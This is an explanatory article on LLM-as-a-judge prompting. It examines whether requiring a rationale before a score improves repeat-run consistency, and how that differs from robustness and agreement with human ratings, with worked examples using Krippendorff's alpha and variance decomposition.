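# Whether asking a language model to justify a rating before scoring makes its ratings more consistent

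## Ratings, reasons and the kinds of consistency

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a lot of the reading and marking that people used to do. Shops use them to sort complaints, researchers try them on student essays, and AI developers use them to compare other models' answers. A language model prompted to rate, compare or label texts is usually called an LLM judge. Its prompt normally contains a rubric, a description of what each score or label requires.

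Many prompts also ask for a rationale, the model's written reasons for its rating. People ask for one partly so that they can read the reasons and object to them, and partly because they believe a model that has to justify a score will score more consistently. That belief could be right for one sense of "consistently" and wrong for another, and whether it is right also depends on how a model produces a score.

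### One complaint, four prompts

Suppose a shop receives this message:

> My order arrived nine days late with two of the six glasses smashed. I have written twice and heard nothing back.

The shop's rubric rates severity from 1 to 5, where 1 is a remark that needs no action, 3 is a loss that a refund or replacement would fix, and 5 is a danger to someone's health, with 2 and 4 in between. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) divide a rating prompt into four parts: a description of the task, the rating criteria, the text itself, and a closing sentence asking for the rating. The shop can change only the closing sentence and keep everything else fixed.

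| Form | Closing sentence of the prompt | A possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Give a severity score from 1 to 5 and nothing else. | 3 |
| Score-first | Give a severity score from 1 to 5, then explain it. | 3. The customer lost two glasses, and a replacement would put that right. |
| Rationale-first | Explain how the rubric applies to this complaint, then give a score from 1 to 5. | A replacement would cover the glasses, but the shop has ignored two messages. 4 |
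| Quotation, then score | Copy the words that bear most on severity, then give a score from 1 to 5. | "two of the six glasses smashed" 3 |

Chiang and Lee call the score-first form "rate-explain" and the rationale-first form "analyze-rate", and other papers use different names. A quotation is easier to check than a free rationale, because a simple text search shows whether the words occur in the complaint. But the model still has to judge which words to quote. The phrase "heard nothing back" is also in the complaint, and it points towards a 4.

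The complaint is deliberately borderline. If a glass had exploded in the customer's hand, all four prompts would probably produce a 5 every time, and the ratings would not show how the prompts differ.

### How a score comes out of the model

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

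A score can therefore depend on reasons the model has already written, but not on reasons it writes later. In the score-first output above, the model writes the 3 before any of the explanation. As Chiang and Lee point out, if someone stopped the model right after the rating, the output would look just like a score-only output. But the instruction to explain is in the prompt, before the score, so it may still shift the ratings even though the explanation cannot.

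In the rationale-first and quotation forms, the model writes its text before the score, so the text can influence the score, but whether it does is an open question. The complaint alone may already make a 3 more likely, and the text may then be a post-hoc rationale, meaning reasons given for a judgement they did not help to form.

Reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of reasoning before the answer, make the four forms harder to tell apart. Such a model may reason at length even when the prompt asks for a bare score, so any score-only result for a recent model may reflect reasoning done before the score. In *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 LLM judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models to keep the judges comparable. They do not extend their results to the same models with reasoning on.

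At the moment the model gives its score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. This is the score distribution. For the glasses complaint it might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Sampling means drawing a score at random according to these probabilities. The chance that two independent runs give the same score is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 42%. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the distribution stays the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of a 3 rises to 0.72, the probability of a 4 falls to 0.26, and two runs match 59% of the time. At T = 0 the software takes the most likely token, so every run gives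 a 3.

Repeat-run agreement has risen from 42% to 100%, but the model's underlying distribution hasn't changed. The model still assigns a third of its probability to a 4, though the repeated runs no longer show it.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a well-known method for rating texts with OpenAI's GPT models, keeps the information by using the whole distribution. It multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results, which gives 3.26 for the complaint. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates the output and that whole-number scores leave many texts tied. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them by sampling 20 ratings at temperature 1. Access is still a problem because most of the providers that Norman and colleagues used do not expose token probabilities.

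A rationale brings in chance at a second point. With sampling on, each run writes a somewhat different rationale, and the score distribution then follows from that particular one. Written out, the overall probability of a score is

P(score) = Σ P(rationale) × P(score | rationale),

where the sum runs over all the rationales the model might write. After one rationale the model may put 99% on a 3, and after another 99% on a 4. Each distribution looks very sure when taken alone, yet repeated runs would still disagree.

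### Why temperature 0 is not a cure

Even at temperature 0, repeated runs are only nearly identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to changes in server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the server, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. These differences are usually too small to affect the output, but if a 3 and a 4 are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks. In a long rationale, one changed word near the start can change the rest of the text.

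The larger objection is that always picking the most likely score doesn't help when that score is wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, at temperature 0.7, and re-ran 11 of the judges on a sample at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature made repeated scores more consistent, with the choice of temperature accounting for 38% to 100% of the variation across repeats, depending on the judge. But it changed severity, meaning how far a judge's marks are above or below the human marks on average, by no more than 9 points. The harshest and most lenient judges differed in severity by 219 points.

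Physics marking gives a similar picture. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a 2026 paper, reports marks from the model DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. When the model marked structured questions without a solution to hand, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 whatever the temperature, against 0.051 between human markers. A correct solution in the prompt brought the error down to about 0.11, and a false one pushed it up to about 0.36. What the model had to read mattered far more than the temperature did. (A stable average error is compatible with individual marks changing from run to run, so this is evidence about accuracy and says little about repeatability.)

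### Three properties that come apart

Repeat-run agreement is how often the model gives the same score when it rates one complaint, such as the glasses complaint, ten times with the same prompt. A rating is robust to irrelevant changes if it stays the same when the rubric is reworded without changing its meaning or, if the model is comparing two complaints, when their order is swapped. Agreement with humans is how closely the model's scores match those that experienced staff give the same complaints. This is a question of validity, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with everybody.

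A judge can easily have high repeat-run agreement without the other properties. One that always prefers whichever answer comes first would agree with itself perfectly, but its verdicts would be worthless. Norman and colleagues found a milder case among real models. They ran every judge at temperature 0 and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeat-run reliability of the judges they tested for it (0.992), but also the worst position bias of all 21, at 19 percentage points. Only one other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined reliability above 0.95 with a bias above 10 points, so the combination isn't typical, but it does show that high repeat-run reliability alone isn't enough reason to trust a judge.

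Rewording the prompt can also change a model's verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from that model's majority verdict for the task. Yagubyan then wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran both versions 20 times each on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Some of these changes are probably run-to-run noise, because when a model splits almost evenly on a task, the majority of 20 runs can change by chance. The study also deliberately used answers that were close in quality, so pairs with an obvious winner would likely give more consistent results.

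Agreement with humans can mean agreeing on the order of the essays or on the scores themselves. In Sunkavalli's data, the correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, including the two that stood 219 points apart. Correlation measures whether a judge puts the essays in roughly the right order, not whether it marks them all too low. Order may be enough for a shop that wants to read the worst complaints first, but a shop that automatically refunds everything rated 4 or above would lose money if its judge scored a point too high.

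Averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove a judge's bias either, though it does give a more precise estimate of the score the judge tends to give. For nine of the 12 judges, a single run already met Sunkavalli's standard for dependable scores. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the error between two trained human raters.

### Krippendorff's alpha

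The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of matching scores, and it has a well-known flaw: it comes out high whenever nearly every text gets the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. It can go below 0 if raters disagree more than chance would have them do. Social scientists commonly ask for at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of ratings.

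Take four complaints that one judge has rated twice:

| Complaint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, so Dₒ = 1/4 = 0.25. The expected disagreement is calculated by pooling all eight scores, regardless of which complaint each belongs to. The eight scores make 28 pairs, and the squared differences between the scores in each pair add up to 79, so Dₑ = 79/28 ≈ 2.82. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/2.82, or about 0.91.

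If the judge had instead given every complaint a 3 on both runs, except for a 4 for complaint B on the second run, the runs would still match on three complaints out of four and Dₒ would still be 0.25. But only seven of the 28 pairs would differ, each by one point, so Dₑ would also be 0.25 and alpha would be 0. The ratings would repeat well but couldn't be used to tell one complaint from another. Krippendorff's guide has a similar example, in which two observers agree on six items out of ten and alpha is only 0.095.

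The calculation also depends on what counts as a large disagreement. With squared differences, a 3 against a 4 is a small disagreement. With unordered categories such as "delivery" and "billing", every mismatch counts the same, and if the table above held category names instead of scores, its alpha would drop to 0.70. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a rating as consistent only if three runs give exactly the same whole number on a scale of 0 to 100, so scores of 71, 72 and 71 would be inconsistent.

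The kind of consistency alpha measures depends on what the columns contain. It measures repeat-run agreement if each column is a run of the same judge, robustness to wording if each is a differently worded prompt, and agreement between raters if each is a different rater. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports alpha between raters for 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Alpha was 0.77 between three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) and 0.36 between three human examiners.

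That last figure is a reason for caution about using human ratings as the standard. Almost all of the gap came from one question, where the grading rules did not cover correct answers that left out a decisive statute. One examiner gave three such answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8, so no judge could agree with all three examiners. On the other two questions, the humans agreed with each other as well as the models did, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group.

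Repeated runs of a single judge can also agree poorly. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran each judge three times. On MT-Bench, a common set of chatbot answers, the alphas were 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The repeats agreed much better when the judges rated summaries, so a figure from one task doesn't carry over to another.

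### From worked arithmetic to ratings

The habit of asking for reasons first comes from arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few example questions with the working written out before each answer, and the models then wrote out their own working. This more than doubled the largest models' success rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the later discovery that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" could trigger the same behaviour without examples.

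Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the working helped in arithmetic. When the model wrote the working after the answer, it performed about as well as with no working. Replacing the working with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, didn't help either. For these problems, the answer seemed to depend on the written steps. But the gains were very small or negative on the easiest problems, which needed only one step. Rating a two-sentence complaint may be more like those problems than a long word problem, since it has no intermediate result to carry forward. The success in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about ratings.

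A year later, G-Eval introduced the phrase "chain of thought" to rating, but used it in a different sense. Liu and colleagues gave the model the task description and the criteria and had it write a list of "evaluation steps". For the shop, the steps might be to read the complaint, work out what the customer lost, compare the loss with the rubric and assign a score. The model writes the list once, from the instructions, and the same list then goes into the prompt for every text, so it contains nothing specific to the complaint about smashed glasses. The model then fills in a form marked "scores ONLY". G-Eval is therefore a score-only prompt with a longer rubric, and its results are not evidence for or against having a model reason about each text.

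The steps had little effect. With GPT-4 rating summaries, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison with ChatGPT and found that the steps raised the correlation for three qualities of a summary and lowered it for the fourth, fluency. For chatbot replies, the steps made no reliable difference on three qualities and lowered the correlation on the fourth. This did not surprise Chiang and Lee, because the generated steps often just paraphrased the criteria. These figures measure agreement with humans, not whether the model would repeat its ratings.

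### Two hypotheses about the reasons

The reasons may help form the judgement. If so, writing that the shop ignored two messages makes that fact affect the score, and the model would have given a different score if it had written only about the glasses. Or the reasons may only accompany the judgement. In that case, the complaint and the rubric have already made the model likely to give a particular score, and it writes reasons that fit that score.

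Reading a model's rationale and score can't show whether the reasons formed the judgement or merely accompanied it, because the rationale should fit the score in either case. Agreement across repeated runs can't show this on its own either. If the reasons form the judgement, they could make ratings steadier by leading the model to the same considerations each time, or less steady if different runs happen to dwell on different details. If the reasons merely accompany the judgement, the distribution at the moment of scoring may still become very sharp, since the model has just written an argument for one particular number, while scores vary across runs as much as before. Finding out whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the rating, or post-hoc requires an intervention, such as changing the written reasons and checking whether the score changes with them.

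## Repeating the same rating with and without a rationale

Researchers can test whether a rationale makes a model's ratings more consistent by having it rate the same answers several times with a rationale and several times without, then comparing how well the repeated ratings agree. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also removed the rubric and other guidance from the prompt, and found that whether the rationale helped depended heavily on what remained in the prompt.

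### Five runs per answer

GPT-4o rated answers from three weaker models on a scale of 1 to 5. The full prompt contained the question, the answer to rate, a rubric describing each score, and a reference answer, which was an example that deserves a 5. This prompt was rationale-first: GPT-4o had to write detailed feedback before giving a score. For the score-only version, Yamauchi and colleagues ended the prompt with the marker that normally comes just before the score, so GPT-4o wrote a number immediately.

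They ran each version five times at temperature 1 and used Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, to measure agreement across the five runs.

The answers came from BiGGen-Bench and EvalBiasBench. BiGGen-Bench covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use, and people wrote the rubrics for each item. EvalBiasBench mixes correct answers with biased ones, which have features that can lead a judge to overrate them. The researchers had GPT-4o write its rubrics, which were meant to give the biased answers lower scores.

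| The prompt contains | BiGGen-Bench, score-only | BiGGen-Bench, rationale-first | EvalBiasBench, score-only | EvalBiasBench, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Reference answer only | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| Rubric only | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.650 | 0.811 |

When the prompt included everything, the rationale made almost no difference on either collection. The large gaps are all in the lower rows. Subtracting alpha from 1 gives the observed disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. On BiGGen-Bench without the rubric, that share was 18% for score-only prompts and 9% for rationale-first prompts. On EvalBiasBench without the reference answer, it was 35% and 13%, respectively.

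### When the prompt leaves the standard unclear

The rationale made ratings more consistent mostly when the prompt didn't make clear what a good answer was. One plausible explanation is that the model then has to supply part of the standard itself. If the shop deleted its severity rubric and asked for only a number, the model would have to define "severe" and rate the glasses complaint in a single step. Writing a rationale first would let it define "severe" before giving the number.

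The rationales don't need to match from run to run for this to work, as long as they lead to the same score. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges wrote a justification before each yes-or-no verdict. They repeated the verdict more than 99% of the time, though the reasons they cited varied between runs. (That result also fits the less flattering possibility that the reasons had little to do with the verdict.)

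On BiGGen-Bench, removing the rubric made score-only ratings less consistent, while removing the reference answer had no effect. On EvalBiasBench, the reverse was true. The source of the rubrics may explain this difference. The BiGGen-Bench rubrics contained human decisions about each item that GPT-4o might not have reached unaided. GPT-4o had written the EvalBiasBench rubrics itself, so it may have been able to work out most of their content without them, whereas a correct answer to compare against would help a lot in spotting a wrong answer that seemed good. But this is a guess based on two collections, and the experiment didn't test it.

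The results from Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that a rationale adds little when the judge has both a rubric and a reference answer. They conclude more broadly that it adds little when the prompt has clear evaluation criteria, but the largest gain from a rationale in their table, from 0.647 to 0.869, came on EvalBiasBench with the rubric still in the prompt and only the reference answer missing. The difference matters because many rating tasks have no reference answer. The shop has a rubric for severity but no example complaint that deserves a 5, so the "rubric only" row applies, and the two collections give very different results in that row.

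Without the EvalBiasBench rubric, contrary to the general pattern, score-only ratings were slightly more consistent than rationale-first ones (0.856 against 0.839). This difference is too small to support a conclusion, since the paper gives no margins of error and the gap is not much bigger than those in rows where the rationale seems to have no effect.

To remove the rubric, the researchers replaced the whole prompt with a general one from MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to give a short explanation instead of detailed feedback. Comparing the two prompt forms within a row of the table is still fair, but the drop from the first row to the second may be partly due to the other changes in wording.

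The second difficulty is that alpha also falls when a judge bunches its scores, as with the shop's judge that gave almost every complaint a 3. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found clear bunching when language models graded exam answers. On six questions with no published rubric, a measure of agreement between judges was 0.466, compared with 0.94 or more on the other questions. The judges' marks were no further apart than on most of the other questions, but the measure was low because the judges gave every answer much the same mark. For the same reason, their marks changed least on these questions when the grading was repeated. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report how widely the scores were spread, so the low score-only alphas could reflect erratic scoring, bunched scores or both.

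### Steady scores can still be wrong

BiGGen-Bench also has human scores, so the researchers could check whether the steadier ratings were better. This table gives the correlation between the human scores and the average of the judge's five scores. It includes a second judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers tested only with a rationale.

| The prompt contains | GPT-4o, score-only | GPT-4o, rationale-first | Llama 3.1, rationale-first |
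|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Rubric only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Without the rubric, GPT-4o's rationale-first alpha barely changed (0.908 with the rubric, 0.909 without), but its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591. Similarly, Llama 3.1's alpha went from 0.806 to 0.807, while its correlation fell from 0.641 to 0.555. The rubric would therefore have seemed unnecessary if only the consistency of repeated ratings had been measured.

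When the prompt had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, asking for a rationale raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487. Supplying both a rubric and a reference answer helped much more, raising the correlation to 0.664 without any rationale. In a further test, a rubric that described only the scores of 1 and 5 worked about as well as one that described all five.

Small language models running on local computers can rate answers consistently but inaccurately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a September 2026 study by Tiwari, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each rated 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't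 explain these low correlations, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

Llama's ratings were more repeatable than Qwen's but less accurate. They differed from the human average by a mean of 27.7 points, against 18.6 for Qwen, mostly because Llama scored too high. On mathematics questions, Llama's scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026). The study doesn't compare prompts with and without a rationale, and it doesn't report the judges' temperature, so a low setting may account for some of the repeatability. The answers being rated all came from GPT-2, a very small model, and judges might do better on more ordinary material.

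*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human ratings made five judges agree more with each other but not with humans. This result concerns agreement between judges, not between repeated runs. Clarifying a rubric without human ratings may only help judges interpret it the same way, whereas people wrote the BiGGen-Bench rubrics, which could therefore give a judge some information about what people value.

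### How much five runs of one model can establish

Only GPT-4o took part in the comparison between score-only and rationale-first prompts, in a version from August 2024. All the material was in English.

Five runs are few for judging how stable a single rating is. When Yagubyan had judges choose between pairs of similar answers, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs. An alpha for a whole collection needs fewer runs because it pools disagreements across many answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, tried up to ten runs and found that the extra runs made no significant difference to alpha. The missing margins of error are therefore a bigger problem than the number of runs. Gaps of 0.09 or 0.22 are probably real, but there is no way to tell whether a gap of 0.01 is.

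### Evidence from other and newer models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the full experiment on newer models, with and without each of the rationale, the rubric and the reference answer. Several studies cover parts of it.

The closest test of the rationale itself is in *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system for evaluating AI tutors. To measure stability, it had four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2) score the same samples ten times each. On the hardest task, rating a whole tutoring conversation, requiring an analysis before the score reduced the variance of the scores. The judges had a detailed rubric but no reference answer, since a tutoring conversation has no single correct version, so the nearest match in the GPT-4o experiment is the "rubric only" row. The result looks more like the one on EvalBiasBench than the one on BiGGen-Bench. There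 wasn't much variance to remove, though. In the main results for this task, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.103 on a five-point scale. The analysis also brought GPT-4.1's average score almost a full point closer to that of human experts, but it made little difference to accuracy for some of the other judges.

An earlier test in *Rating Roulette* found that prompting judges to reason step by step didn't make them more reliable. The judges had to decide whether a summary was faithful to an article, using a prompt that listed five kinds of error. Their alphas over three runs were 0.326 for Llama 3.1, 0.628 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 for Qwen 3. The last two are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before answering anyway. The same 70B Llama model reached 0.806 on BiGGen-Bench, even at a higher temperature. The tasks and scales differ too much for a strict comparison, but the task can matter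 more than the prompt.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, nearly ran the missing comparison. One of their five initial prompts put the verdict before the explanation, but they dropped it before the repeat runs because its verdicts were slightly less accurate. The three prompts used in the repeat runs all put the explanation first. Over five runs at temperature 0, each of 12 judges agreed with itself at least 95.54% of the time, and results differed by no more than 0.37% between the prompts, whether or not they spelled out detailed criteria. This matches the rationale-first figures for BiGGen-Bench, where removing the rubric also didn't affect consistency across repeats. However, yes-or-no verdicts at temperature 0 leave little room for any prompt to affect consistency.

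Lin's study used the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, three times each. Lin varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, but did not vary whether the prompt asked for a rationale. Going from low to high effort made repeated marks more consistent, cutting their standard deviation from 0.080 to 0.038 of full marks for Luna and from 0.038 to 0.026 for Sonnet. The average mark hardly changed.

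Lin also removed guidance from 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left agreement between judges about the same, at 0.888 against 0.880. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.628, and reasoning effort then began to affect the marks themselves. Luna's marks differed from those the judges as a group had given with the full rubric by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This resembles the pattern in GPT-4o's ratings, where extra reasoning helps most when the judge has to work out the standard for itself. But each judge graded the stripped-down versions only once, so there are no repeated marks to compare. Running those versions several times at each level of effort would test whether the GPT-4o result holds for current reasoning models.

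## How a rationale narrows the spread of possible scores

When a language model writes its reasons before scoring, the distribution of its possible scores usually becomes much narrower. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this distribution directly in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They did not rerun the model and count matching scores, and their result doesn't show that giving reasons makes ratings repeatable. They also found that the narrower distributions often came with lower accuracy.

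### Four judges with and without an explanation

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers trained to evaluate texts. The rationale-first prompt asked for a brief explanation before the score, and the score-only prompt asked for just the score. The test items came from MT-Bench and RewardBench, a similar collection. Each item has a question and two answers, one of which people preferred.

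In the simplest version of the task, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. In another version, the judge saw both answers and named the better one. This table gives the average standard deviation of the score distribution, with the range of options rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and task | RewardBench, score-only | RewardBench, rationale-first | MT-Bench, score-only | MT-Bench, rationale-first |
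|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer | 0.103 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1, scoring one answer | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.186 |

The rationale narrowed the distribution of scores every time. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, the spread fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 of a point on the nine-point scale.

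Wang and colleagues then turned each distribution into a score, either by taking the likeliest score or by taking the probability-weighted mean, as G-Eval does. Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the judge gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, with a tie counting as half. It therefore measures agreement with humans. These are the results for single-answer scoring on RewardBench:

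| Judge | Likeliest score, score-only | Likeliest score, rationale-first | Mean, score-only | Mean, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 60.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 64.3 | 75.2 | 64.6 |

Leaving out the rationale raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the rating was the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. When a rationale puts nearly all the probability on one score, the mean is almost the same as the most likely score, so calculating the mean gains little.

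Across all the tasks and test sets, the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. This part of the result seems to hold up well. Yamauchi and colleagues also found that averaging sampled scores worked better than taking the model's top choice, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually beat using a single score.

The case against the rationale is less general. With the mean, judges did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons, which covered four judges, five sets of items, and answers scored singly or in pairs. But GPT-4o did better with a rationale on three of the five sets when it scored single answers, and also when it used a 99-point scale. The rationale mostly hurt the small models.

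Even the small models needed the rationale when they had to name the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus chose correctly 75.4% of the time with a rationale and 33.4% without one, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in a single step is too hard for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than the narrower spread of scores hurts. Prometheus reached 80.9% without a rationale when it scored each answer instead of naming a winner, which fits that explanation. However, Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt for each setting, and a figure as low as 33.4% may be partly due to the prompt's wording.

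### A certain judge can still change its mind

For the rationale-first prompts, Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Each answer therefore got only one explanation, and they measured the spread of scores that remained after it. This measurement leaves out the variation that sampling different explanations would add.

The law of total variance separates these two sources of variation. If S is the score and R is the rationale, then

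Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R]).

E stands for an average over all the rationales the model might write. The variance over repeated runs is therefore the average variance within a rationale plus the variance between rationales. The within-rationale part is the uncertainty that remains after the model has written its reasons, and the between-rationale part is how much the expected score varies from one rationale to another. Wang and colleagues' figures apply only to the within-rationale part.

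Suppose a score-only judge gives a complaint a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is 4 and the variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The table shows two things that could happen if the shop asks for a rationale first.

| Prompt and result | Variance within a rationale | Variance between rationales | Total variance | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
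| Score-only | – | – | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Half the rationales lead to a certain 3, half to a certain 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Every rationale leads to a certain 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In both rationale-first rows, the score looks completely certain given a single rationale. Across repeated runs, however, the variance doubles in one row and falls to zero in the other.

The middle row also shows that whether a rationale improves consistency can depend on the measure. With a rationale, two runs match more often (50% against 37.5%), but the variance doubles because runs that disagree are now always two points apart. The ratings would therefore look more consistent than score-only ratings by a count of exact matches, but less consistent by a measure based on squared differences, such as the form of Krippendorff's alpha that Yamauchi and colleagues used.

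The GPT-4o figures give a rough idea of how much rationales would have to differ to cancel the narrowing. If 0.103 and 0.039 are typical standard deviations for a single answer without a rationale and with one, the variances are 0.0106 and 0.0015, a difference of 0.0091. Repeated ratings would then be no steadier than those given without a rationale if the expected score varied between rationales with a standard deviation of √0.0091, or about 0.095. That is roughly three quarters of a point on the nine-point scale, which seems plausible for a borderline text.

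Some indirect evidence suggests that rationales do differ this much. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o both a rubric and a reference answer, its alpha over repeated runs was about the same with or without a rationale. If the rationale narrowed the score distribution there as it did for Wang and colleagues, differences between rationales must have restored most of the variation that the narrowing removed. In the prompts where the rationale did raise alpha, the rationales presumably supported more similar scores. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments used different prompts and texts and neither measured both parts of the variance.

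Researchers at Google met the same problem with reasoning models. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that a judge's verdict distribution is "sharply peaked" once it has written its reasoning. They nevertheless treat any single verdict as noisy and collect several, each with its own reasoning. (In a different setting, *ODAR* (2026) applies the law of total variance to reasoning tasks and assumes that contradictory lines of reasoning add more variance than differences in wording do. For ratings, nobody in this group of studies has measured the split.)

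### When the lost spread mattered

A wide distribution can contain useful information about the text that is lost when only the most likely score is kept. This is clearest when two answers have the same most likely score. Without a rationale, that happened on 17% of RewardBench items for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those items, the mean score still picked the answer people preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

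Ties are a problem for anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that used only about 20 score levels gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. The judge's scores could still correlate well with the reference scores overall, because both tended to be low when all the answers to a question were poor. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27.

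Sometimes, however, the spread only reflects incomplete reasoning. Suppose the shop's rubric said that ignoring two messages always raises a complaint to a 4. Any probability the model still put on a 3 would then be a mistake, and a rationale that mentioned the messages would improve the rating by removing it. But if the rubric didn't cover ignored messages and experienced staff split evenly between 3 and 4, an even split would describe the complaint best, and a rationale that led the model to put nearly all its probability on 3 would make the rating worse.

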